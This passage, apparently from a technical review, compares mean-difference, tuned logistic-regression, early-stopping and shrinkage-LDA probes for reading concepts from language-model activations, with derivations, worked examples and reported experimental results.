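Defenders of δ reply that a correction exists but is hard to estimate, because twenty examples contain little reliable information about how thousands of coordinates vary together. A badly estimated correction may be worse than no correction, as it is in unregularized LDA.

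The correction may also be small in practice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the logistic regression direction with δ for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine between them was between 0.94 and 0.99 in three of the four cases. In the fourth, honesty in Qwen, the classes overlapped more and the cosine was 0.80, the same 37-degree tilt as in the four-point example. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such harder cases, where a better detector would be most useful. On a task about conflicting instructions, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that plain δ, the covariance-corrected version and logistic regression all separated the classes cleanly.

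Pairing the training examples can remove some of the noise from the estimate. If each positive example has a negative partner on the same topic and of the same length, subtracting one from the other cancels whatever they share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* notes. This shrinks the term in the accuracy formula that depends on n. It does not reduce δᵀΣδ, because a new text has no partner to subtract, so its variation in topic and length remains.

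The defenders' reply is weakest when only one class is rare. The covariance Σ describes variation within a class, so if both classes share it, thousands of negative examples can help estimate it even when there are only three positives.

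## The case for a logistic probe with a tuned penalty

Comparisons that favor the mean-difference direction δ often test it against logistic regression with no penalty, as Ng and Jordan did, or with a penalty fixed in advance, as Said and colleagues did. Tuning the penalty changes the comparison because δ is then one of the directions logistic regression can return.

### The penalized loss

A logistic probe with an L2 penalty minimizes

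$$L_\lambda(w,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

On separable data, doubling w and b still lowers the first term, but it also multiplies the second by four, so repeated doubling eventually raises the total. Setting w and b to zero gives a total of log 2, or about 0.69. The minimum total can't be higher than that, so the best w has length at most √(2 log 2/λ), and it is unique. The constant b has no penalty, but it stays finite if the training set contains both classes.

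Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero shows what the solution looks like:

$$w=\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i\,y_i\,x_i,\qquad r_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)}}$$

Here rᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label for example i. It is near 0 for examples far on the correct side of the boundary and near 1 for those far on the wrong side. Since rᵢ never exceeds 1, example i can add no more than xᵢ/(λn) to w. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero also requires the rᵢ to have the same total over the positives as over the negatives.

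Together these conditions mean that w is always a multiple of the rᵢ-weighted average of the positive activations minus the rᵢ-weighted average of the negative activations. A logistic probe gives more weight to the examples it classifies least confidently, whereas the mean difference weights all the examples in a class equally.

### From the mean difference to the maximum margin

If λ is very large, w is close to zero and every score is close to b. The constant then settles at log(π/(1−π)), where π is the share of positives in the training set. Every positive has rᵢ = 1−π and every negative has rᵢ = π, so the weights within each class are equal. Writing m₊ and m₋ for the class means,

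$$w\approx\frac{1}{\lambda n}\left[(1-\pi)\,n\pi\,m_+-\pi\,n(1-\pi)\,m_-\right]=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\lambda}\,\delta$$

As λ falls, w grows, the rᵢ spread out, and its direction moves away from δ. On separable data, the direction of w approaches the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero. The four points that illustrated Marks and Tegmark's objection to logistic regression show this whole shift. The table gives the penalized solution for these points and its accuracy on new points with noise of standard deviation 0.4 in both coordinates.

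| λ | Angle between w and δ | Accuracy on new points |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0° | 80% |
| 10 | 1.5° | 81% |
| 1 | 11° | 90% |
| 0.1 | 27° | 97% |
| 0.01 | 33° | 98% |
| Approaching 0 | 37° | 98% |

A weak penalty does best here because the four training points are noise-free. With a few noisy examples in thousands of dimensions, noise would cause much of the movement away from δ, and a larger λ would do better.

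The main argument for tuning the penalty is that a search over λ that extends far enough includes δ at one end. The tuned probe can therefore rank new examples worse than δ does only if the search picks a bad λ. Whether a researcher can avoid a bad λ with only a handful of labels is a separate question.

The argument is about ranking, and accuracy can behave differently. With unbalanced classes, w shrinks toward zero as λ grows while b stays at log(π/(1−π)), so the probe eventually gives every example the majority label. With 3 positives and 1,750 negatives, b is about −6.4, and the probe is 99.8 percent accurate without flagging anything, though its AUROC is still that of δ. Anyone tuning λ on unbalanced data should therefore use AUROC or reset the threshold at each λ.

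Sometimes a penalty at the strong end of the range works best. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an earlier finding that, for two equally common Gaussian classes, the best ridge strength is infinite at every ratio of examples to dimensions, with both the hinge loss and the squared loss. This is expected when the variance is the same in all directions, because Σ⁻¹δ is then parallel to δ and there is no correction to learn. When one class is more common, the best strength is finite, and the drift toward the majority label may be part of the reason.

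Between the two ends, the penalized probe makes a partial correction for correlated noise. For balanced classes, and while the scores are still small, a second-order expansion of the loss gives the direction

$$w\propto(\hat\Sigma+4\lambda I)^{-1}\,\delta$$

where Σ̂ is the within-class covariance of the training examples and I is the identity matrix. Along a principal direction in which the examples have variance μ, the probe divides δ's component by μ + 4λ. If μ is far above 4λ, this is nearly the full correction that linear discriminant analysis (LDA) would make. If μ is far below 4λ, the component is simply scaled by a constant, as in the plain mean difference. The probe thus corrects for noise mainly in the directions where the training examples vary most, without anyone having to invert a covariance matrix.

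The same formula shows a limit of the L2 penalty. It penalizes weight equally in all directions, so if a concept lies in a very low-variance direction, the probe can give that direction the large weight it needs only if λ is small. But a small λ also lets the probe fit noise in every other low-variance direction.

No penalty can make up for a shortage of examples in one class. With three positives, the weight vector w is a weighted average of those three minus a weighted average of the negatives, whatever the penalty strength λ. If all three are about banking, the positive average will include that topic at every λ. Tuning also won't correct for a confound such as length if the validation examples share it, because a probe that relies on length will score well on them.

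### Why default settings mislead

The software library scikit-learn, which many researchers use to fit probes, expresses the penalty through a parameter C that multiplies the summed loss. Dividing its objective by Cn gives the averaged form above with

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{Cn}$$

so a small C means a strong penalty. The default is C = 1. With 20 labels that gives λ = 0.05, which means little until it is compared with the curvature of the loss.

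At w = 0, the curvature of the average loss along a direction is a quarter of the mean squared projection of the activations onto it. Suppose d = 4,096 and each coordinate has been standardized to unit variance. The total variance of 4,096 is then spread over only about 20 directions if there are 20 examples, so each has a variance of about 205 and a curvature of about 51. If the loss were exactly quadratic with this curvature, the penalty would multiply the unpenalized solution by 51/(51 + λ). The default, λ = 0.05, would shrink the solution by only 0.1 percent, so it barely constrains the fit. Setting C = 0.001 gives λ = 50, which would shrink the solution by about half.

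The logistic loss isn't quadratic, but for nearly perpendicular examples and balanced classes the exact solution is easy to find. All the rᵢ are then about equal, and every training example has a score s on the side of its label that satisfies s = r·d/(λn), with r = 1/(1 + eˢ). Solving for s with n = 20 and d = 4,096 gives:

| C | λ | Score of each training example | Probability assigned to its label |
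|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6.5 | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 2.7 | 93% |
| 0.001 | 50 | 1.1 | 74% |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 0.2 | 55% |

These figures hold even if the labels are random. A probe with the default penalty fits 20 random labels with 99.8 percent confidence.

The useful range of C depends on d much more than on n. The curvature is d/(4n) and the penalty is 1/(Cn), so the ratio of penalty to curvature is 4/(Cd), which does not depend on n as long as n is well below d. The two are equal at C = 4/d, which is about 0.001 for d = 4,096. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) uses C = 0.001 on standardized activations. Real activations concentrate their variance in a few directions, where the curvature can be far above the average, so a search meant to include δ may need to try even smaller values of C.

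The strength of the penalty at a given C also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the curvature by 100, which makes the penalty 100 times weaker relative to the data. Residual-stream activations often grow from layer to layer, so without standardization the same C may give a strong penalty early in the model and a negligible one near the end. Comparing layers with C fixed at 1 then partly measures this difference in penalty strength.

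### Few examples, nearly perpendicular

A default penalty distorts the direction of w less when there are very few examples. If the training activations are nearly perpendicular and have similar lengths, no example is much harder to classify than another, so the rᵢ stay nearly equal at every λ, and even the maximum-margin probe points almost along δ. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) proves a version of this. Under such conditions, the maximum-margin classifier is a sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label and a positive weight, and the weights all have the same order of magnitude.

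The earlier example with 20 random activations and 4,096 independent coordinates shows how close the maximum-margin direction can be to δ. Each example's maximum-margin weight depends on the sum of its small inner products with the other 19 examples and on its own length, which varies slightly. These differences make the weights vary by about 7 percent, and the cosine between the maximum-margin direction and δ is about 0.997. In this setting, an unpenalized probe, a penalized probe and the mean difference would all make nearly the same predictions, apart from differences in their thresholds and confidence.

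The variation in the weights is roughly √(n/d_eff), where d_eff is the effective dimension. With 20 examples and an effective dimension of 48, the variation is about 65 percent and the cosine is roughly 0.84, although the approximation is crude by that point. The choice of λ therefore starts to affect the direction once n is no longer much smaller than d_eff.

The penalty also matters less when labels are abundant. With n far above d, the training data are no longer separable and the average loss determines w well by itself. Penalized and unpenalized probes then become similar, and both may beat δ if the noise is correlated across coordinates. So the penalty should make the most difference at intermediate n, where an unpenalized probe has enough examples to move away from δ but not enough to move in the right direction. This account would fit both a tie among all the methods at n = 20 and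 a large advantage for tuning at n = 500.

### Early stopping

Ending gradient descent early has much the same effect as a penalty. Start with w and b at zero. Every example then has rᵢ = 1/2, and a first step of size η takes w to

$$w_1=\frac{\eta}{2}\left[\pi\,m_+-(1-\pi)\,m_-\right]$$

For balanced classes this is ηδ/4, a multiple of the mean difference. For unbalanced classes the bracket is parallel to δ only if the activations have been centered on their overall mean. With 3 positives, 1,750 negatives and no centering, the first step points almost directly away from the mean of the negatives, a direction that may have little to do with the concept.

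As training continues, w turns from δ toward the maximum-margin direction, so stopping early gives a probe between the two.

For least squares, the correspondence with a ridge penalty is precise. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, study gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps and compare training for a time t with a ridge penalty of λ = 1/t. Let s be the variance of the training examples along one of their principal directions. The two methods multiply the least-squares fit along that direction by

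$$g_{\text{ridge}}=\frac{s}{s+\lambda},\qquad g_{\text{stop}}=1-e^{-ts}$$

Both factors are near 0 for low-variance directions and near 1 for high-variance directions. They are 0.09 and 0.10 at ts = 0.1, 0.50 and 0.63 at ts = 1, and 0.91 and nearly 1 at ts = 10. Early stopping thus separates the directions it uses from the ones it ignores somewhat more sharply.

The stopping factor is at most 1.30 times the ridge factor. Ali and colleagues use this to prove that the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights, at every t and for any set of true weights. For predictions on new data, they prove the same bound only on average over possible true weights. If both methods are tuned perfectly, the average error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 dimensions, the lowest errors of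 the two methods differed by 0.4 percent.

Results for the logistic loss are looser than those for least squares. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the curvature of the logistic loss changes as w moves, so the exact formulas for least squares don't carry over. They compare t steps of size η with a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt) and prove that the two weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart and that the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

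In the example with 20 standardized activations, a step size of 0.02 is about the inverse of the curvature. One step then corresponds to λ = 50, the same as C = 0.001, and 1,000 steps correspond to λ = 0.05, the same as the default C = 1.

However, a 45-degree bound is loose. In the four-point example, δ and the maximum-margin direction are only 37 degrees apart, so the bound would hold even if training time and λ were unrelated. On separable data, the angle eventually goes to zero because both paths approach the maximum-margin direction, but researchers stop training early to avoid getting that close to it.

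Wu and colleagues also study the benefit of early stopping. They assume Gaussian activations and labels that follow a noisy logistic model, with at least as many dimensions as examples, so the training set is separable although the classes overlap. With a well-chosen stopping time, the loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows, and the probe's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. Without stopping, the loss on new data goes to infinity and the predicted probabilities stay wrong by a constant amount.

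Their result about classification error applies to every probe that fits its training set perfectly. For a class of problems in which the number of dimensions grows slightly faster than the number of training examples, n, the excess error of every such probe shrinks no faster than about 1/√(log n). Halving that bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy.

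In a simulation with n = 1,000 and d = 2,000, both the loss and the error on new data were close to optimal at a suitable stopping time, then rose as training approached a perfect fit. The variances fell as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the effective dimension was only 2.5. This illustrates the earlier point that a low effective dimension does not protect an unpenalized probe.

*Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) notes that most earlier work on the logistic loss describes only where gradient descent ends up if it runs forever. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) shows that early stopping achieves the best worst-case rate when the data come from two classes that each form a cloud around their own mean, which is the case closest to a probe's.

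These guarantees use a stopping time that depends on the true weights, which nobody knows. Wu and colleagues state that their result is a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time and not a usable algorithm.

The usual substitute is to stop training when performance on a validation set is best. Setting aside a validation set is easy when data are plentiful. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, for instance, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tuned a penalty on a fifth of a dataset built from 50,000 sentences. With 20 labeled examples, a fifth is four, so validation accuracy can take only five values.

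Holding those four examples back also weakens the probe. In the earlier example with 50 directions of equal variance, training the mean difference on 16 labels instead of 20 lowers its expected accuracy from 85 to 83 percent. A researcher can recover this loss by retraining on all 20 labels for the same number of steps, but will still have chosen the stopping time using only four examples.

Early stopping corresponds to a penalty when the probe is trained by plain gradient descent from zero. Adam divides each coordinate's gradient by its recent size, so its first step moves every coordinate by the same amount and keeps only the signs of δ. If δ's coordinates are roughly Gaussian, the cosine between that step and δ is about 0.80. Stopping Adam early still regularizes the probe in some way, but one can't tell which λ would be equivalent.

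### The RAPTOR experiments

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test of a tuned penalty on language-model activations, using a method called RAPTOR (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe). They used six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, three from the Qwen2.5 family, two from Llama 3.1 and one Gemma. Their six datasets cover the sentiment of film reviews, true and false statements about cities, general-knowledge claims (CommonClaim), altered facts (CounterFact), hate speech (HateXplain) and sarcastic headlines. They trained a separate probe on the last token's activation at every layer.

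RAPTOR uses five random splits of the data, each with 64 percent for training, 16 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. It standardizes the activations with training-set statistics and fits 100 probes, with λ from 10⁴/n down to 10⁻²/n, which corresponds to C between 0.0001 and 100. It keeps the λ with the best validation accuracy and breaks ties in favor of the stronger penalty. Then it refits on the training and validation data together, rescaling λ so that C stays the same.

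Two of the baselines are relevant here. One is the same probe with λ = 1/n, which is scikit-learn's default of C = 1. The other is the mean difference of the raw activations, with a threshold midway between the class means. The table gives test accuracy averaged over all models and datasets.

| Method | Average over all layers | Layer with best validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned penalty (RAPTOR) | 81.9% | 86.6% |
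| Fixed penalty, C = 1 | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Mean difference, midpoint threshold | 74.7% | 82.7% |

At the best layer, the default probe beats the mean difference by less than one point, and the tuned probe beats it by four. The random splits account for very little of these differences, since the standard deviation of each model's average across splits was at most 0.5 points.

On the CommonClaim dataset, the mean difference at the best layer beat the logistic probe with the default C = 1 in all six models, by up to four points. The tuned probe beat the mean difference in all six, by three to four points. A researcher who tried only the default would have concluded that logistic regression was the worse method. The largest gain from tuning on any dataset was also on CommonClaim, in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where accuracy rose from 65.6 to 73.4 percent. On the statements about cities,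 nearly every result was between 98 and 100 percent, and tuning made no useful difference.

The four-point advantage over the mean difference may overstate what the penalty contributes. Gao and colleagues did not tune the baseline's midpoint threshold, which is a poor choice if one class varies more along δ than the other. Part of the gap may therefore come from the threshold, and that part would have disappeared if they had compared AUROC. RAPTOR also standardizes the activations and the mean-difference baseline doesn't, so the strong-penalty end of RAPTOR's range is the mean difference of standardized activations, and no penalty in the range gives plain δ. The comparison with the C = 1 probe has neither problem, since the two methods differ only in λ.

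RAPTOR also did about as well as xRFM, a much more elaborate nonlinear method based on kernels. RAPTOR was 0.3 points ahead at the best layer, and the two were level when averaged over layers. In a second test on CounterFact that kept all statements about the same subject in the same split, RAPTOR's lead on that dataset fell from 1.9 points to zero. Gao and colleagues did not report results for the mean difference or the fixed penalty under this stricter split.

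To measure how stable the directions were, they refitted each method 20 times, each time dropping a random 20 percent of the training and validation data, and took the average absolute cosine between the resulting directions. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median was 0.90 for the tuned penalty, 0.81 for the default (C = 1) and 0.99 for the mean difference, δ. Tuning therefore closes about half of the gap in stability between the default penalty and δ, which remains the most reproducible direction. All these figures overstate stability, because any two of the reduced datasets share about 80 percent of their examples. Said and colleagues, who compared directions from separate halves of their topics, found much lower agreement.

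Gao and colleagues explain the link between accuracy and stability with a theoretical model. Activations are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, labels follow a noisy logistic model along a true unit direction v, and n and d grow together at a fixed ratio. The learned weights then split into two parts:

$$\hat{w}=\alpha\,v+\sigma\,u$$

where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The signal α and the noise σ converge to fixed values that depend on n/d, on λ and on the strength of the signal, and a system of three equations determines them. Test accuracy depends on the learned weights only through the ratio α/σ. If two probes come from independent samples, their noise is nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between them is about

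$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}$$

With α = σ, the probe points 45 degrees away from the true direction. The two classify 75 percent of new examples the same way, and the cosine similarity between two such probes is 0.5. With α = 3σ, the agreement rises to 90 percent and the cosine similarity to 0.9. Changing λ changes both α and σ, and accuracy is highest where α/σ peaks, which may be at an intermediate penalty. In this model, the λ that gives the most accurate direction also gives the most stable one.

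The model has equal variance in all directions and class means that differ only along v, so it contains no correlated noise for a probe to subtract. The ability to subtract such noise is the main reason to prefer logistic regression over δ. The theory therefore describes how a penalty controls noise, but not how much a probe gains by correcting for shared variation such as topic or length.

The theory also predicts that accuracy depends on n through the ratio n/d. The subsampling test of this prediction, which held d fixed, is weaker evidence than its high correlations suggest, because each correlation is computed from only six training-set sizes and Gao and colleagues report it for whichever λ made it highest. The predicted accuracies also use statistics from a second classifier fitted to the same activations.

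RAPTOR's main results also come from far more than a few labels. For example, the spacing between its accuracies on the statements about cities implies about 300 test statements per split, which leaves about 960 for training and 240 for choosing λ. This amount of data is closer to the intermediate range, where tuning should help most, than to the 20 labels for which advocates of the mean difference make their strongest case.

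## The case for estimating the covariance and shrinking it

The mean-difference direction δ does not account for correlated noise, and a penalized logistic probe corrects for it only indirectly. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), introduced by Ronald Fisher in 1936, corrects for it explicitly by estimating the within-class covariance Σ and using the weights Σ⁻¹δ. With few labels, whether LDA is worth using depends on whether a stabilized estimate of Σ is accurate enough to help, and whether unlabeled activations can supply some of the information.

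### Subtracting correlated noise

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the quadratic terms in the log-odds cancel and a linear score remains:

$$\log\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)}=\left(x-\tfrac{1}{2}(m_++m_-)\right)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here m₊ and m₋ are the class means and π is the share of positives. No other score has a higher AUROC under this model. For balanced classes, the best possible accuracy is Φ(M/2), where M = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) is the distance between the class means relative to the noise.

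A case with two coordinates shows how much the correction can be worth. Suppose a concept raises coordinate 1 by one unit on average and leaves coordinate 2 unchanged. Longer texts raise both coordinates, so within each class both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Then

$$\delta=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.95\\0.95&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

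The mean difference uses only coordinate 1. Its scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the class averages are one unit apart, so it is 69 percent accurate. LDA subtracts 0.95 times coordinate 2 from coordinate 1, which cancels most of the effect of length. The class averages stay one unit apart, but the standard deviation drops to 0.31, so accuracy rises to 95 percent.

A bad estimate of the correlation can lower accuracy. A probe built on an estimate of −0.5 would add half of coordinate 2 instead of subtracting it, and its accuracy would fall to 63 percent. That mistake is unlikely with two coordinates, because 20 examples determine the correlation to within about 0.02. But there are millions of correlations to estimate from the same 20 examples when the probe has 4,096 coordinates.

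### Why the plain estimate fails

The covariance has d(d+1)/2 distinct entries. The usual estimate, Σ̂, averages the products of the examples' deviations from their class means. With two classes, n examples give only n − 2 independent deviations, so Σ̂ has no inverse when n is below d.

Having more examples than dimensions doesn't solve the problem immediately. Marčenko and Pastur showed in 1967 that if the true covariance is the identity, so that every eigenvalue is 1, the eigenvalues of Σ̂ spread over the interval

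$$\left[\left(1-\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,\ \left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2\right]$$

as n and d grow together. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, work this out for a model with 3,072 dimensions. With 20,000 examples the eigenvalues run from 0.37 to 1.94. LDA divides by them, so it gives some directions five times as much weight as others for no reason except chance.

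For balanced Gaussian classes, a standard approximation gives the accuracy of LDA when the same n examples supply both Σ̂ and the estimate of δ:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{M^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-d/n}}{\sqrt{M^2+4d/n}}\right)$$

The factor √(1−d/n) reflects the loss from errors in the covariance, and the term 4d/n reflects the loss from errors in δ. With M = 3, an ideal probe would be 93 percent accurate.

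| Examples per dimension (n/d) | Range of estimated eigenvalues (all truly 1) | Accuracy of plain LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.002 to 3.8 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 83% |
| 6.5 | 0.37 to 1.9 | 91% |
| 400 | 0.90 to 1.1 | 93% |

With 20 examples in 4,096 dimensions, Σ̂ has 18 eigenvalues that are each about 200 and 4,078 that are exactly zero. Using the pseudo-inverse, as Bickel and Levina did, confines the probe to the 18 dimensions with nonzero eigenvalues and discards nearly all of δ.

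*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) reports a similar failure in a family of dimension-reduction methods related to LDA. When each class has the same number of examples, the pseudo-inverse in these methods removes exactly the subspace that contains the differences between the classes. What remains is so arbitrary that running the same computation on a different number of processor threads changed accuracy by up to 12 points, and by 57 in one case. Adding a small amount to every eigenvalue instead of using the pseudo-inverse made the results reproducible, and this version beat the best of the old ones in 45 of 48 settings.

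### The shrinkage estimator

Shrinkage averages the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma+\alpha\tau I,\qquad \tau=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}$$

τ is the average variance per dimension and α lies between 0 and 1. Averaging pulls every eigenvalue toward τ, so the matrix has an inverse whenever α is above zero. Dividing by 1 − α turns it into Σ̂ + λI with λ = τα/(1−α), which gives the family of probes

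$$w_\lambda\propto(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

Jerome Friedman proposed this form of LDA in 1989 as part of regularized discriminant analysis. A very large λ gives δ, and a λ near zero gives plain LDA if Σ̂ has an inverse.

When n is below d, the family is best understood as a modified mean difference. Let e be the variance of the training examples along one of their principal directions. Up to overall scale, w_λ multiplies the component of δ along that direction by λ/(e+λ) and leaves the rest of δ unchanged. It therefore reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class differ most. As λ goes to zero, those components disappear and every training example in a class gets the same score, so the probe fits the training set perfectly. In the case with 20 examples and 4,096 equal variances, taking λ to zero removes only 18 dimensions, so the probe remains about as accurate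 as δ.

A penalized logistic probe follows almost the same path while its scores are small, with four times its penalty in place of λ. The two methods then differ mainly in how they set the strength. Logistic regression needs a validation set, while for LDA Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf derived a formula in 2004 that needs only the training examples:

$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\frac{V}{G}\right),\qquad G=\|\hat\Sigma-\tau I\|_F^2,\qquad V=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|u_i\|^4-\|\hat\Sigma\|_F^2\right)$$

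Here uᵢ is example i minus its class mean, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. G measures how far the estimate is from the target, and V estimates how much of that distance is sampling noise. If all of the distance is noise, α is 1 and the probe becomes δ.

For Gaussian data whose effective dimension d_eff is far below d, V is about (tr Σ)²/n and G is about tr(Σ²) + (tr Σ)²/n. Their ratio simplifies to

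$$\alpha\approx\frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{n+d_{\text{eff}}},\qquad \lambda\approx\tau\,\frac{d_{\text{eff}}}{n}$$

α depends on the size of n relative to the effective dimension rather than d. With an effective dimension of 48, α is about 0.7 at 20 examples, 0.2 at 200 and 0.02 at 2,000.

However, a good estimate of the covariance may not give the best probe. The Ledoit–Wolf formula minimizes the expected squared error of the matrix, which depends mostly on the large eigenvalues. But LDA uses the inverse, where errors in the small eigenvalues matter most. Shen and Dong (2025) similarly point out in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* that these estimators do not optimize the inverse for classification.

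Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the whole family on the instruction-tuned models LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used 5,882 true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark and 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews, and held out about half of each. They tried 13 values of λ between 0.001τ and 1,000τ. Every training set had fewer than d examples.

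Detection worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with held-out AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean-difference end. This is strong evidence that real activations contain correlated noise worth correcting, and that an estimate from fewer examples than dimensions can be good enough to correct it. But 1,000 reviews is far more than most people would call a few labels.

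### Covariance without labels

Computing the within-class covariance requires labels, because each example has to be compared with the mean of its own class. The total covariance, Σ_T, measures deviations from the overall mean and requires none. The two differ by one term:

$$\Sigma_T=\Sigma+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

Multiplying Σ_T by the LDA weights gives

$$\Sigma_T\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta=\left(1+\pi(1-\pi)M^2\right)\delta$$

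The bracket is a scalar, so Σ_T⁻¹δ points in the same direction as Σ⁻¹δ. Sadeghi and Becker use this identity to explain how a probe's weights relate to the difference between the classes. The same argument works after adding λI to both matrices.

In principle, a researcher can estimate the covariance from unlabeled activations drawn from the same distribution, and needs labels only to estimate δ. Unlabeled activations are easy to collect, and running a model on 40,000 texts gives about ten examples per dimension.

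More examples greatly improve the estimate of shared noise. Suppose one direction, such as text length, has variance 100 and all the others have variance 1. If s = 99 is the excess variance, random-matrix theory gives the angle θ between the estimated direction and the true one as

$$\cos^2\theta\approx\frac{1-(d/n)/s^2}{1+(d/n)/s}$$

With d = 4,096, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.56 for 20 examples and 0.99 for 1,750. If the direction's excess variance is below √(d/n) times the background variance, the estimate contains almost no information about the direction. With 20 examples, that threshold is about 14 times the background.

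But the identity requires the δ inside Σ_T to be the same vector as the δ that LDA corrects, as it is when both come from the same labeled examples. If Σ_T comes from a large unlabeled pool and δ is estimated from 20 labels, the pool contains the true difference, while the estimate also includes an error. Multiplying by Σ_T⁻¹ then treats the concept as noise. Compared with Σ⁻¹, it divides the signal by 1 + π(1−π)M² and leaves most of the error unchanged.

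In the earlier example with 50 directions of equal variance, a probe trained on 20 labels is 85 percent accurate. Dividing by the exact total covariance of a balanced pool cuts the signal by a factor of 3.25 and lowers accuracy to 66 percent. If only 1 percent of the pool is positive, the factor is 1.09 and accuracy is 84 percent. Unlabeled activations are therefore safest when the concept is rare in them, which is usually true in monitoring for misbehavior. Estimating the covariance from labeled negatives alone avoids this problem, provided the positives vary in the same way.

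Sadeghi and Becker, Qu, Bhandari and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues estimated the covariance from labeled examples. Their results show what a covariance correction can do on language models, but not whether a covariance estimated from an unlabeled pool would work too.

### What scaling does to the strong-penalty end

Researchers often rescale activations before they fit a probe. Plain LDA doesn't depend on this choice. If a matrix A transforms every activation, the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ and the mean difference becomes Aδ, and converting the resulting weights back to the original coordinates gives Σ⁻¹δ again, as long as A has an inverse. Regularized probes do depend on it, because a penalty treats all the transformed coordinates alike. A strong penalty pushes the weights toward the mean difference of the transformed activations, which in the original coordinates is

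$$w\propto A^{\top}A\,\delta$$

| Scaling | Strong-penalty direction in the original coordinates | Quantities to estimate besides δ |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw activations) | δ | None |
| Standardization | D⁻¹δ, a diagonal version of LDA | d variances |
| Whitening | Σ⁻¹δ, full LDA | d(d+1)/2 covariances |

D is the diagonal of Σ. Standardizing with within-class standard deviations, as Shen and Dong do, gives exactly diagonal LDA. Common software uses total standard deviations instead, which slightly reduces the weight on the coordinates where the classes differ most.

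Another option is to divide each activation by its own length. The divisor differs between examples, so this is not equivalent to applying a fixed matrix A. Under a strong penalty, the probe's direction approaches the difference between the classes' average unit vectors. Dividing by length removes variation in overall size but does not put the coordinates on the same scale.

Standardization matters because a few coordinates may have far larger values than the rest. Suppose the class means differ by a vector δ of length 3 across 50 coordinates of variance 1. With 20 labels, the raw mean difference gives 85 percent accuracy. Adding one coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 and no signal lowers this to about 59 percent, because the error in that coordinate's mean difference is larger than the length of δ. Standardizing restores the accuracy to 85 percent. It requires estimating only one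 variance per coordinate, and 20 examples determine each standard deviation to within about 17 percent.

The same raw penalty also has very different effects in different models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Gemma's raw δ had a large component that did not help detection.

### Why whitening amplifies noise

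Whitening can fail even when the covariance is known exactly. It gives all d directions variance 1, which raises the effective dimension to d. Learning from a few examples was possible because the effective dimension was low.

The following approximate accuracies illustrate this for 4,096 directions with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and an effective dimension of 48. The classes differ along a single direction, where their means are three standard deviations apart. That direction has a variance of either 1 (a loud concept) or 0.001 (a quiet concept). All three probes estimate δ from the labels, and the last two use the true Σ.

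| Probe | Loud concept, 20 labels | Loud concept, 2,000 labels | Quiet concept, 20 labels | Quiet concept, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 93% | 93% | 50% | 54% |
| Shrinkage, λ = 0.01 | 80% | 93% | 54% | 79% |
| Full whitening | 56% | 86% | 56% | 86% |

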